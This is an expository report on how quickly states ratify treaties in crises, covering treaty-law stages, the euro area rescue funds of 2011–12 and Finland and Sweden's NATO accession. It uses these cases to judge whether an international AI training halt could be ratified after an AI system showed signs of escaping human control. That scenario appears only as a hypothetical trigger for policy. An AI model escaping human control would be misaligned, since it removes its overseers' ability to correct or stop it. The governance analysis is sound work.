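# How quickly states have ratified international agreements under crisis pressure

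## How a state becomes bound by a treaty, and what takes the time

Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells the other parties to a treaty that it consents to be bound. States usually take a year or more to ratify a treaty, but in some crises parliaments have approved an agreement within weeks or months. Those cases are probably the best evidence on whether governments could ratify an international halt in time after an AI system showed signs of escaping human control, or would need to have ratified it beforehand.

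An AI halt is an internationally agreed stop to the training of the most capable AI systems. Advance ratification means ratifying that obligation before the event or finding that activates it (its trigger). Designs for such agreements already exist. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which AI safety institutes could have development paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examine what limits on AI would involve.

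The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules of treaty-making. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" can be as binding as a "convention". The Vienna Convention was itself slow to enter into force, taking 3,901 days from its opening for signature on 23 May 1969 to 27 January 1980.

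A treaty passes through roughly seven stages: negotiation, signature, parliamentary approval, deposit, entry into force, domestic implementing law and actual operation. The order can vary, since many governments pass the implementing law before they ratify.

### Negotiation and signature

Government delegates negotiate the text. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can act for a country without special authorization. Anyone else who signs normally needs full powers, a document that one of those three must issue to a named person. The United Nations *Treaty Handbook* (2012) suggests naming at least two people, in case one is unavailable. Adopting the text requires the consent of every state that drafted it or, at an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting. No rule limits how long the talks may last. Disagreement delays them, and their length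 is hard to measure because officials often consult informally well before the first formal session.

Signature is the act by which a government accepts the text, usually without yet being bound. The "usually" matters. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention lets states express their consent by signature, by an exchange of documents, by ratification or one of its equivalents, or by any other means they agree on. Under Article 12, a signature binds a state at once in any of these cases:

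- the treaty gives signature that effect;
- the negotiating states otherwise agreed that it should;
- the state's intention to that effect appears from its representative's full powers, or the state expressed it during the talks.

Article 13 contains a similar rule for exchanges of documents. Article 14 makes ratification necessary when the treaty or the negotiating states require it, or when a state signs on that condition. A state that never signed can often join later in a single step, called accession (Article 15).

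International law would allow governments to be bound by an AI halt the day they sign it. Binding signature is common in treaties between two states but rare in those with many parties. Exceptions include a 1997 agreement on vehicle inspections and the 1998 Tampere Convention on telecommunications in disaster relief, which lets each state choose between a binding signature and ratification.

An ordinary signature still has some effect, because Article 18 requires a state that has signed to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers could argue over whether a large training run would defeat the purpose of an AI halt that no state had yet ratified, and the run could finish before they settled the question. A signatory can also end the duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States and Israel did with the Rome Statute, the treaty that established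 the International Criminal Court.

### Parliamentary approval, ratification and deposit

Parliamentary approval is the domestic vote that allows a government to ratify. Constitutions differ on which treaties need a vote, how many chambers must vote and by what majority. A full parliamentary calendar, an election, a hostile majority or a court case can delay the vote. As the United Nations explains, states sign subject to ratification to gain time for domestic approval and legislation, and they generally face no deadline under international law for completing these steps.

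After a parliament approves a treaty, the head of state, head of government or foreign minister must still sign an instrument of ratification, a short document that identifies the treaty and declares the state's intention to be bound by it. News reports often call the parliamentary vote "ratification", which can mislead because the vote alone does not bind the state internationally. Under Article 16, the instrument normally takes effect when states exchange it or deposit it with the depositary, the body or government that keeps the treaty's records. The depositary for more than 550 treaties is the UN Secretary-General, whose office normally records the day an instrument reaches headquarters in New York as the date of deposit. The office may accept an emailed copy if the original follows promptly.

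The paperwork can take as little as a day. Longer gaps between a vote and a deposit tend to have political or legal causes. A government can finish its domestic procedure and still hold the instrument back, perhaps to wait for a court or for other countries.

### Entry into force

A treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it when it enters into force. Article 24 lets the negotiators set the conditions for this, and they normally include an entry threshold, which is the number or kind of ratifications the treaty needs. The threshold they choose can affect the date of entry into force more than anything a single parliament does.

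Most treaties enter into force once a set number of states have joined, whichever states those are. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) gives examples ranging from two states, for a 1956 convention on slavery, to forty for the 2003 tobacco convention and sixty for the Rome Statute. A low threshold brings a treaty into force sooner, but the treaty binds only the states that have joined. An AI halt treaty with a threshold of ten could enter into force without any of the countries that train frontier models.

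Some treaties enter into force only when the states that have ratified them account for a set share of a total. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 parties to the UN climate convention, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 needed eleven ratifications, from states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the ozone-destroying chemicals it controls. The protocol did not define "estimated global consumption", so the Secretary-General had to have the parties confirm the figures before announcing that the treaty was in force. They did so just in time for the planned date of 1 January 1989. A threshold based on shares of the world's computing power would risk the same problem. The ESM Treaty, which created the euro area's permanent rescue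 fund in 2012, used shares of the fund's own capital, which were easier to work with.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratify it, and thirty years later it has still not done so. Those states were chosen because they had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiating conference. Each is a required state, meaning that the treaty cannot enter into force or cannot work unless that state ratifies it. A state can also be required in practice without being on a list. Scholefield and colleagues think their AI treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

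The strictest threshold requires the consent of all the negotiating states. Under Article 24, this is the default if the text contains no rule and the states agree on none. The six founders of the European Economic Community chose unanimity in 1957. According to the United Nations, the default has never applied to a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve.

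Demanding thresholds usually cause delay, but negotiators accept them so that the countries that matter take part from the start.

Most treaties also add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months after the last required deposit, so that states can pass laws and the depositary can notify everyone. The UN Watercourses Convention, which covers shared rivers and lakes, was to enter into force on the ninetieth day after the thirty-fifth deposit. Until then, as the commentary on the convention's *Article 36* explains, a state that has ratified is only a "contracting state", not yet a "party". Negotiators in a hurry can drop the wait. The agreement that set up the International Vaccine Institute in 1996 had no waiting period and needed only three deposits.

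### Provisional application

Article 25 lets states apply a treaty, or part of one, before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or they agree to it in some other way. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, gives urgency as one reason for doing so. Provisional application normally creates binding obligations while it lasts, and a state that breaches them is responsible under international law.

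Provisional application is easy to end. Unless the states agree otherwise, any of them can stop by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party, and the International Law Commission declined to set a minimum notice period. This would be a serious gap in an AI halt, since a government that changed its mind could lawfully resume training almost at once. The Commission also stresses that provisional application is not a way to bypass domestic procedures, and some countries' laws may rule it out altogether. When the United Nations General Assembly welcomed the Commission's guide in December 2021, it underlined that provisional application is voluntary.

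When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention during an emergency in 2013, it declared that it would apply the convention provisionally, although the text has no clause on provisional application. Neither the other parties nor the organisation that runs the convention objected. The International Law Commission treats such one-sided declarations as exceptional, and thinks the other states should accept them expressly rather than by staying silent.

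Provisional arrangements can also last. Commodity agreements often have such strict thresholds for entry into force that willing governments bring them into force provisionally among themselves. By 2003, five of the six successive cocoa agreements since 1972 had never definitively entered into force.

### Implementing law and actual operation

A treaty binds states, and many countries also need a domestic law to bind companies. An AI halt would probably require new legal powers to inspect data centres and penalise developers. Ministries have to draft that law and parliaments have to pass it. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty, so a cautious government passes its legislation before depositing its instrument of ratification. A dispute over a domestic enforcement bill can therefore delay ratification even when nobody objects to the treaty.

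Someone then has to run the verification system. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country settled the details of inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites this as a precedent for leaving such details out of the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each party thirty days after entry into force to declare its weapons and production sites. An AI halt would presumably need a similar inventory of chips and data centres, and inspectors who know what to look for.

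If states ratified in advance, signature, parliamentary approval, deposit and entry into force would all happen before the trigger. Ratification alone would not produce the inspectors. Governments that wanted a halt to be working soon after a warning would also have to prepare the last two stages in advance.

### Where the clock starts and stops

With this many stages, "it took three months" could refer to many different periods. Suppose a fictional country, Arcadia, helps negotiate an invented treaty on AI training.

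| Event | Date | Days since previous event | Days since talks opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks open | 10 January | – | 0 |
| Arcadia signs | 10 April | 90 | 90 |
| Arcadia's parliament approves | 9 July | 90 | 180 |
| Arcadia deposits | 7 October | 90 | 270 |
| Treaty enters into force | 5 January | 90 | 360 |
| First inspection | 5 April | 90 | 450 |

Arcadia's chief negotiator, the speaker of its parliament and the head of its new inspectorate can each truthfully say that the treaty took three months, but each means a different three months. The last figure, 450 days, is the time from the opening of talks to the first check of a data centre.

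The day counts in the following cases run from each country's signature to its deposit, with negotiating time given separately. Both dates are usually on public record, but the start of negotiations is often a matter of opinion. By this measure, Arcadia took 180 days, after 90 days of negotiation.

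## The euro area's rescue funds, 2011 and 2012

The euro area's debt crisis led to two fast approvals within twelve months. In 2011 the 17 countries that then used the euro took 84 days to approve enlarging a temporary rescue fund. In 2012 a treaty creating a permanent fund entered into force 238 days after signature.

The crisis started in Greece. In early 2010 investors came to doubt that the Greek government could repay its debts, and they demanded higher interest, which made repayment harder. The doubts spread to other indebted euro area members. None of them could devalue, since they no longer had their own currencies, and a "no-bailout" clause in EU law barred governments from taking on one another's debts. Over the weekend of 7 to 9 May 2010 the governments agreed to lend instead, through a new European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF). The EFSF, a company under Luxembourg private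 law, borrowed on the markets against guarantees from the euro area governments and lent the money to countries in trouble on condition that they cut their deficits and made reforms. Ireland turned to it in late 2010 and Portugal in 2011.

Governments had announced that the EFSF could lend €440 billion. But some of its guarantors lacked a top credit rating, so the fund could keep its own top rating only by lending no more than about €250 billion, according to the chapter *Expanding the EFSF toolkit* in the permanent fund's official history. By the summer of 2011 Greece needed a second loan, and investors were losing confidence in Spain and Italy, whose debts were far larger.

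### Enlarging the temporary fund

On 21 July 2011 the euro area's leaders agreed to give the EFSF new powers to buy government bonds from investors, lend to countries as a precaution, and lend to governments that needed to prop up their banks. Guarantees would rise from €440 billion to €780 billion so that the fund could lend the full €440 billion. The amendment required unanimity, so all 17 countries had to approve it through their own procedures.

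The 84 days run from that summit to the last parliamentary vote on 13 October. This count understates the time taken to approve the higher guarantees, which governments had promised on 11 March. Finance ministers finished the legal text on 20 June, as Agence Europe reported in *European rescue fund* (2011), and most countries had not yet ratified the resulting amendment when the July summit agreed on new powers. Ireland's finance minister told the Oireachtas (2011), the Irish parliament, that the amendment signed on 8 September incorporated the earlier one. The higher guarantees therefore took 216 days from promise to final approval. The new powers took 84 days, with 49 spent on drafting and 35 on the remaining approvals.

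It is debatable whether the EFSF's founding agreement was a treaty. Kröger and Mair (2015), in *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law*, report that the German government regarded it as a civil-law contract, which did not need the parliamentary approval that Germany's constitution requires for political treaties. The Bundestag, the lower house, had to vote anyway, because the constitution also requires a law for any new state guarantee. It approved the enlargement on 29 September, 70 days after the summit, by 523 votes to 85. The case is still useful evidence because every country had to agree, so a single parliament could block the enlargement.

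### Slovakia votes twice

Slovakia chose to vote last. It had adopted the euro only in 2009, and many Slovaks resented helping Greece, where, politicians said, salaries were about three times as high. In August 2010 it had refused to contribute to the first Greek loan. Enlarging the EFSF would raise Slovakia's guarantees from €4.4 billion to €7.7 billion. Three of the four parties in Prime Minister Iveta Radičová's coalition were in favour, but the fourth, the liberal Freedom and Solidarity (SaS), thought that Greece should go bankrupt and that new loans mainly protected foreign banks. The Warsaw think tank OSW reports in *Slovakia* that the coalition leaders therefore decided to let every other country go first.

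Radičová's allies offered SaS a veto over individual loans and the freedom to vote against the planned permanent fund in return for its support. SaS wanted the whole coalition to reject that fund, and it turned down the final offer on 11 October, shortly before the debate. Radičová then made the vote a question of confidence in her government.

The amendment needed 76 votes, a majority of the 150 seats, but got 55. Nine members voted against and 60 abstained, as Balogová (2011) reported in *Coalition splits, government falls*. The 21 SaS members stayed away, and their votes would have brought the total to 76. Most of those who abstained belonged to Smer, the largest opposition party. Its leader, Robert Fico, supported the enlarged fund but had asked for early elections in return for his party's votes.

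The government fell that night. The next day the three remaining coalition parties agreed with Smer that parliament would first pass a constitutional law shortening its own term, with an election on 10 March 2012, and then approve the fund. Parliament approved the fund on 13 October by 114 votes to 30, with three abstentions, according to the news agency SITA, in *Slovak Parliament Approves Expanded Eurozone Bailout Fund*. Smer won 83 of the 150 seats in March, and Fico became prime minister again.

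According to the EFSF (2011), Slovakia's president signed the amendment on 17 October and it entered into force the next day, 89 days after the summit. Within hours of the vote, the president of the European Commission, José Manuel Barroso, had called the enlarged fund "fully operational", as CNNMoney's *Slovakia gives OK to Europe bailout plan* (2011) reported. But according to the EFSF's own announcement, its staff were still working out the technical details of the new powers and waiting for written confirmation from all the governments.

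Slovakia had less than 2 per cent of the euro area's population and about 1 per cent of its output, as elEconomista noted, yet the unanimity rule let it hold up the other sixteen countries. The vote failed even though a large majority of the Slovak parliament favoured the measure. Smer supported the policy but had more to gain by withholding its votes for two days. An AI halt could be delayed in the same way if it needed ratification by a state whose government depends on a small coalition partner, even if most members of parliament thought the halt was urgent.

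### Two treaties for a permanent fund

Governments had meant the EFSF to be temporary. In December 2010 EU leaders decided to replace it with a permanent fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), with its own capital. They also agreed to add a paragraph to Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, confirming that countries using the euro could set up such a fund.

Euro area governments created the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) through a separate treaty among themselves. Vítor Gaspar, a former Portuguese finance minister quoted in the ESM's history, thought that creating it inside the EU's own institutions would have taken much longer. The drafting began quickly. Benjamin Angel, a European Commission official, printed the statutes of all the international financial institutions he could find and shut himself in his office with them for two days.

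Finance ministers signed the *Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism (ESM)* on 11 July 2011. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 17 signatures and no ratifications for that version. Ten days after the signing, a leaders' summit gave the rescue funds new powers, which made the text out of date, and another summit in December made further changes. Ministers signed a new version on 2 February 2012. It included the additional lending tools and an emergency voting procedure, and it left out most of the earlier language about making private investors share losses.

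The count of 238 days starts from this 2012 signature. The permanent fund came into being 444 days after the signing of the 2011 treaty and about 650 days after the decision of December 2010. Officials and members of parliament had therefore known most of its design for a long time when the ratifications began. A treaty negotiated from nothing after a shock would not have that advantage.

Governments wanted the 2012 treaty in force by 1 July, a year earlier than they had first planned. Only seven of the 17 countries had deposited their ratifications by that date. The treaty entered into force on 27 September 2012, 88 days late but about nine months ahead of the original schedule.

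### The 17 deposits and the 90 per cent threshold

The deposit dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Treaty establishing the European stability mechanism*, and the capital shares from the contribution key annexed to the treaty.

| State | Deposit in 2012 | Days from signature | Share of capital (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 April | 60 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
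| Greece | 10 May | 98 | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| Slovenia | 30 May | 118 | 0.4 | 23.6 |
| Belgium | 26 June | 145 | 3.5 | 27.1 |
| Cyprus | 28 June | 147 | 0.2 | 27.3 |
| Finland | 29 June | 148 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Slovakia | 29 June | 148 | 0.8 | 29.9 |
| Spain | 2 July | 151 | 11.9 | 41.8 |
| Portugal | 4 July | 153 | 2.5 | 44.3 |
| Netherlands | 13 July | 162 | 5.7 | 50.1 |
| Malta | 19 July | 168 | 0.1 | 50.1 |
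| Austria | 30 July | 179 | 2.8 | 52.9 |
| Luxembourg | 31 July | 180 | 0.3 | 53.2 |
| Ireland | 1 August | 181 | 1.6 | 54.8 |
| Italy | 14 September | 225 | 17.9 | 72.7 |
| Germany | 27 September | 238 | 27.1 | 99.8 |
| Estonia | 3 October | 244 | 0.2 | 100.0 |

The median ratification time was 153 days, or about five months, which was Portugal's figure. Eleven of the 17 deposits fell between late June and the start of August, near the July target and the summer recess, so the deadline probably sped up ratification even though governments missed it.

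Some parliaments were much faster than these dates suggest. *Ratification Requirements and Present Situation in the Member States* (Novak 2012), a European Parliament note, lists the national votes. Portugal's parliament approved the treaty on 13 April, 71 days after signature and 82 days before the Portuguese deposit. Greece's parliament approved it on 28 March, 43 days before the Greek deposit. Slovakia's new parliament approved it on 22 June, only a week before the Slovak deposit. *Slovak MPs approve bailout fund*, in The Slovak Spectator, reports that 118 of the 144 members present voted in favour. The members had first rejected a proposal from Richard Sulík, the leader of SaS, to wait for Germany.

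Political upheaval did not always cause delay. The Dutch government resigned on 23 April, and a month later the lower house approved the treaty by 100 votes to 47, with help from opposition parties.

Under Article 48, the treaty entered into force once states with at least 90 per cent of the fund's capital had deposited. There was no waiting period, so Germany's deposit brought it into force the same day. The rule also meant that any state with more than 10 per cent of the capital could block the treaty alone. The capital was €700 billion, so that meant a share above €70 billion, which four states had:

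- Germany, with €190.0 billion;
- France, with €142.7 billion;
- Italy, with €125.4 billion;
- Spain, with €83.3 billion.

The other 13 states held less than 23 per cent between them. The two largest, the Netherlands and Belgium, had 9.2 per cent together, so no two of the 13 could have blocked the treaty, though the Netherlands, Belgium and Greece together could have. Slovakia had held up the EFSF a few months earlier, but with 0.8 per cent it could not block this treaty alone.

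The 90 per cent rule saved only six days, because Estonia deposited its ratification on 3 October. The rule was useful mainly because it prevented a lost vote or court case in a small country from blocking the treaty, as either could have done under a unanimity requirement. A 2021 revision of the treaty does require every member to ratify, and it has stalled.

A threshold of this kind would suit an AI halt if negotiators could agree on what to measure. The treaty could take effect without countries that train no frontier models, but it would still require those that train the most to ratify. The threshold would not hurry the large states. In 2012, two of the four states that could each block entry into force alone were among the last three to deposit their ratifications.

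### How France and Germany shortened their procedures

France was the fastest because its government started at once and used an accelerated procedure, in which each chamber normally reads a bill once instead of twice. The government tabled the ratification bill on 8 February, six days after signing the treaty. A committee reported on the bill on 14 February, according to CVCE's *Ratification*, a collection of documents on the treaty. The National Assembly approved it on 21 February by 256 votes to 44, and the Senate on 28 February by 169 to 35. Parliament therefore finished 26 days after the signing, and France deposited its instrument of ratification 34 days later.

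Most Socialist members abstained in both chambers, which let the treaty through without committing the party to it. France may have hurried partly because it had elections that spring and its parliament would do no legislative work until June. If the government had missed the February sittings, it might well have deposited its ratification in the summer, with most of the other states.

Germany's fastest approval came in 2010, when it passed the law allowing the first EFSF guarantees in 11 days. Members of parliament from the governing parties introduced the bill on 11 May. Government bills normally go first to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, which has several weeks to comment, but this bill skipped that step because it came from members of parliament. The budget committee heard experts and amended the text on 19 May. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat both approved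 it on 21 May, and the president signed it the next day. Kröger and Mair point out that this was the usual legislative procedure, only much faster.

Germany was slower with the ESM Treaty. The Bundestag first debated it on 29 March 2012, its budget committee heard experts on 7 May, and both chambers approved it on 29 June, 148 days after signature. They saved time only on the final votes, which the Bundestag held on a Friday afternoon and the Bundesrat that same evening. Neither usually sits at those times, but the government wanted the matter settled before the summer break.

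Part of the delay was political. The government was putting five bills through parliament together, including one to approve the Fiscal Compact, a separate treaty on budget discipline that needed a two-thirds majority. The ESM Treaty needed only a simple majority, but the government sought two-thirds for that as well, to guard against constitutional objections. It therefore needed the votes of the Social Democrats and the Greens, who asked for a tax on financial transactions and measures to support growth. On 21 June the government agreed to pursue both. The Bundestag had planned to vote on 25 May, so the bargaining delayed the vote by about five weeks. Other governments that tie an urgent treaty to one requiring a larger majority will probably face similar delays.

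### The court cases in Germany, Estonia and Ireland

After the German vote, the president, Joachim Gauck, still had to sign the laws before Germany could deposit its ratification. Opponents were already preparing complaints to the Federal Constitutional Court, and on 28 June, the day before the vote, the court asked Gauck not to sign until it had ruled. About 37,000 people eventually joined the complaints, more than in any previous constitutional case in Germany. In a poll in early September, 54 per cent of Germans hoped the court would block the fund.

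The complainants argued that the treaty could commit Germany to payments that its parliament had not approved. Under the court's earlier rulings, the right to vote includes a right to a parliament that still controls the budget, so any voter could bring such a claim. The complainants asked for a temporary injunction, which would have stopped Gauck from signing until the court had decided the whole case.

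Requests for a temporary injunction normally lead only to a quick comparison of the harm from acting with the harm from waiting. The judges thought this was not enough, because Germany could not easily leave the treaty if it later proved unconstitutional. They therefore made a summary review of whether the laws violated the constitution, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for the issue of temporary injunctions* (2012) explains. A commentary on the ruling, *Yes, but one more thing*, suggests that the usual comparison would have strongly favoured an injunction. Another, *Sense of déjà vu*, argues that an injunction would have thrown the markets into turmoil. The summary review let the judges avoid both an injunction and approval without scrutiny. It took until 12 September, 75 days after the parliamentary vote, whereas a full ruling could have taken years.

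The court let ratification go ahead on two conditions. Both had to be secure under international law:

- Germany's liability could not exceed its €190.0248 billion share of the capital without the consent of its representative, who needs parliamentary approval.
- The fund's secrecy rules could not prevent the Bundestag and Bundesrat from receiving full information.

The first condition dealt with an ambiguity in the treaty. Article 8 capped each member's liability at its share of the capital. Article 25 allowed the fund to demand more from the other members if one failed to pay, and it did not mention a limit. The judges thought the cap probably applied there too, but they wanted certainty.

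Amending the treaty would have sent it back to every parliament that had already approved it. Representatives of the member states instead issued a joint interpretative declaration, a statement of how they understood the treaty, in Brussels on 27 September. It confirmed the cap for every member and allowed the fund to inform national parliaments. It also described both points as an essential basis of the states' consent to be bound. Germany deposited its instrument of ratification that day, 15 days after the ruling.

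Italy deposited its ratification two days after the German constitutional court's ruling. Its government had planned to approve the treaty in coordination with Germany, so it may have been waiting for the court. If both countries had deposited in July, the treaty would have passed the 90 per cent mark that month. On that assumption, the German case delayed the fund by about two months. The July target date would have been missed anyway, because countries with only 29.9 per cent of the capital had deposited by then, and Germany and Italy would have raised the total to about 75 per cent.

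In Estonia the objection came before the parliamentary vote. On 12 March Indrek Teder, the Chancellor of Justice, who checks laws against the constitution, challenged the treaty's emergency voting procedure, arguing that it could deprive the country of control over its own money. Estonia's possible contribution came to about 8.5 per cent of its annual output. According to the ESM's history, the Supreme Court upheld the treaty on 12 July, reasoning that instability in the currency threatened Estonia more than the restriction on its parliament's powers did. Parliament had been waiting for the ruling, and Estonia deposited its ratification 83 days later.

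Ireland ratified the ESM treaty while a court challenge to it was still open. Thomas Pringle, a member of parliament, argued that the treaty broke EU law and the Irish constitution. The Supreme Court refused to stop ratification but referred questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union on 31 July, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-370/12, Pringle*. Ireland deposited its instrument of ratification the next day. The referendum on the Fiscal Compact on 31 May probably delayed Ireland more than the case did, since parliament had planned to vote on the ESM only afterwards.

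The EU court used an accelerated procedure and ruled for Ireland on 27 November, with all 27 judges sitting. It also held that the fund, which had already started, did not have to wait for the amendment to Article 136 to enter into force. The amendment needed ratification by every EU country and entered into force only on 1 May 2013.

The German and Irish cases suggest that a lawsuit delays ratification mainly when it keeps the person who has to sign from signing. An AI halt would presumably attract lawsuits too, perhaps from developers who stood to lose a large investment. A government that wanted to ratify quickly would need to know whether its courts could delay the signature, and for how long.

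### Whether parliaments were rushed

Peter Kažimír, who became Slovakia's finance minister after the 2012 election, thought Europe's problem was that it could not respond within a few weeks or months. But many members of parliament complained that governments were asking them to approve huge commitments with little time or information.

In May 2010, Germany's Bundestag approved guarantees of €123 billion 17 days before ministers signed the agreement that the guarantees were for. The government could raise the amount by a fifth. All three opposition parties objected that they had not seen the agreement's legal terms. The Social Democrats accepted the rescue itself but said that the government had never shown why the markets required such haste.

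Germany's Constitutional Court later agreed with some of the complaints. The 2011 law had let a committee of nine members take urgent or confidential decisions about the EFSF on behalf of the whole Bundestag, and in February 2012 the court ruled most of that arrangement unconstitutional. On 19 June 2012, ten days before the ESM vote, it also ruled that the government had failed to keep the Bundestag properly informed about the ESM (*Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings*, 2012).

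Defenders can reply that the safeguards worked, since those rulings went against the government in the middle of the crisis. Parliament also won changes. In 2010 the budget committee made the government promise to submit the missing legal details before it issued any guarantees. In 2012 the committee expanded the ESM financing bill with four paragraphs on parliament's rights, which together were longer than the original bill. They require the full Bundestag to approve each new rescue programme, and Germany's representative at the fund must vote no without that approval.

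The defence is convincing for Germany in 2012, when parliament had three months and used them, but weaker for May 2010. Even in 2012, the committee's amendments governed only how Germany would supervise its own representative. No parliament changed the treaty's text, because a parliament that receives a signed treaty can usually only accept or reject it. Some of the judicial review also came too late to prevent ratification. The EU court ruled in Pringle's case two months after the fund had come into being, and the German court did not give its final ruling rejecting the 2012 complaints until March 2014, as FIRSTonline reported. If either court had found the treaty unlawful at that stage, the governments would have had to undo an institution that was already operating.

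Slovakia's parliament did reject an agreement, so its power to do so was real. SaS called the confidence vote blackmail, and foreign leaders pressed Slovakia to reconsider. In the two days between the rejection and the second vote, the parties negotiated the date of an election but did not change the agreement.

### What held the markets while ratification ran

During the ESM's long ratification, the euro area still had a rescue fund in the EFSF, which kept lending to Ireland, Portugal and Greece. In July 2012 the EFSF also took on a programme for Spain's banks, which the ESM later took over. Governments had looked for ways to stretch the EFSF's resources in late 2011. One idea was to multiply its lending power up to five times, but this proved too ambitious, according to the ESM's *Meeting at the opera*.

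The European Central Bank (ECB) could act much faster because it needed no parliament's approval. On 7 August 2011, 17 days after the leaders agreed to enlarge the EFSF, the ECB signalled that it would buy Spanish and Italian bonds. The next day the interest rate on Spain's ten-year bonds fell by 0.88 percentage points to 5.16 per cent, and Italy's fell by 0.80 points to 5.28 per cent. The relief was brief, and credit rating agencies downgraded both countries again in October.

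The ECB's announcements in 2012 had a more lasting effect. On 26 July, while the German case was pending, ECB president Mario Draghi promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro. On 6 September, six days before the Karlsruhe ruling, the bank announced a programme for buying the bonds of countries that accepted conditions from one of the rescue funds. Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell before the ESM had lent anything.

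The fund had not yet started work on 27 September. Its board of governors, made up of finance ministers, still had to approve everything from rules of procedure to the tax treatment of salaries. Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the ministers' meetings, planned the first session for 8 October, according to the Associated Press (2012), which was 249 days after the treaty was signed. Staff had been preparing since September 2011 and finished the founding documents on laptops borrowed from the European Investment Bank.

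Governments could wait this long because the temporary fund and the central bank were already in place to contain the danger. AI has no equivalent of either. While parliaments considered a halt, dangerous training could continue unless developers stopped voluntarily or their own governments made them stop.

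## Finland and Sweden join NATO, 2022 to 2024

Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, the Western military alliance, on 18 May 2022. Its promise of mutual defence did not cover them until they became members, which took 321 days for Finland and 659 for Sweden. Half of NATO's 30 members ratified the accession protocols within 40 days of signing them, and 28 had done so within 101 days. Hungary and Türkiye caused nearly all the remaining delay.

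### From the invasion to the signing

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Finland shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for two centuries. Both were close partners of NATO, but Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, protects only members. In May the Finnish parliament backed membership by 188 votes to 8 after a 14-hour debate, according to The Irish Times' *Finnish parliament backs Nato membership bid*.

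NATO can invite a new country only if every member agrees, so Türkiye was able to block the applications at first. It lifted its objection on 28 June, and the alliance's leaders invited both countries at their Madrid summit the next day. Officials completed the accession talks in one day, on 4 July, according to NATO (2022). On 5 July the 30 members signed one protocol for each country, 131 days after the invasion and 48 days after the applications.

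The Finnish protocol has three articles (Canada Treaty Series, 2024). It enters into force when every member has notified the US government of its acceptance. NATO's secretary general then invites Finland to accede, and Finland becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession in Washington. The protocol has no waiting period, so Finland could join on 4 April 2023, the same day that Türkiye became the last of the 30 members to deposit its acceptance.

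### How long each country took

The figures below are in days from signature to deposit. They come from the Dutch Treaty Database's entries for the accession protocols of Finland, Sweden, North Macedonia and Montenegro. North Macedonia and Montenegro joined NATO under the same kind of protocol, but without a comparable emergency.

| | Finland (signed 2022) | Sweden (signed 2022) | North Macedonia (signed 2019) | Montenegro (signed 2016) |
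|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 133 | 291 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0 | 65 | 243 |
| Iceland | 1 | 1 | 281 | 35 |
| Norway | 2 | 2 | 163 | 266 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 260 | 180 |
| Germany | 15 | 15 | 196 | 349 |
| France | 42 | 42 | 306 | 334 |
| United States | 44 | 44 | 296 | 337 |
| Hungary | 269 | 611 | 168 | 53 |
| Türkiye | 273 | 570 | 306 | 131 |
| Median of all signatories | about 40 | about 40 | 162 | about 249 |
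| Deposits within 101 days | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 6 of 29 | 5 of 28 |

Sweden also needed a thirty-first acceptance, because Finland had become a member in the meantime. Finland gave it on the day it joined.

The typical country ratified Finland's and Sweden's accessions about four times as fast as North Macedonia's and six times as fast as Montenegro's. The war in Ukraine is the obvious explanation, though probably not the only one. Finland and Sweden were rich, well-armed democracies that had trained and operated with NATO forces for years, and some parliaments might have ratified quickly even without the war.

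The time to entry into force improved much less, because it depends on the slowest member. The last deposit came after 273 days for Finland, compared with 364 for Montenegro and 407 for North Macedonia, which were close to the year that the House of Commons Library gives as usual. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, called Finland's the "fastest ratification process in NATO's modern history" in BGNES's *Statement by the Secretary General on Finland's membership in NATO*. Sweden's protocol was signed on the same day as Finland's and had the same 28 quick ratifications, but it took about 200 days longer than North Macedonia's.

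Many parliaments approved the protocols well before their countries deposited the ratifications. By 22 July, 17 days after the signing, 18 of the 30 countries had approved the protocols but only nine had notified Washington, according to a tally in *Finland and Nato* (2022). Romania's Chamber of Deputies approved them in an extraordinary session on 20 July by 227 votes to none, with two abstentions, according to Agerpres' *Romania ratifies Finland's, Sweden's NATO accession protocols* (2022). Romania deposited its ratification 33 days later. Such gaps did no harm here because everyone was waiting for Hungary and Türkiye anyway, but they could matter in a treaty without a holdout.

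### Approval before signature

Denmark, Iceland and Norway ratified within two days because their parliaments had voted before there was a signed treaty to vote on.

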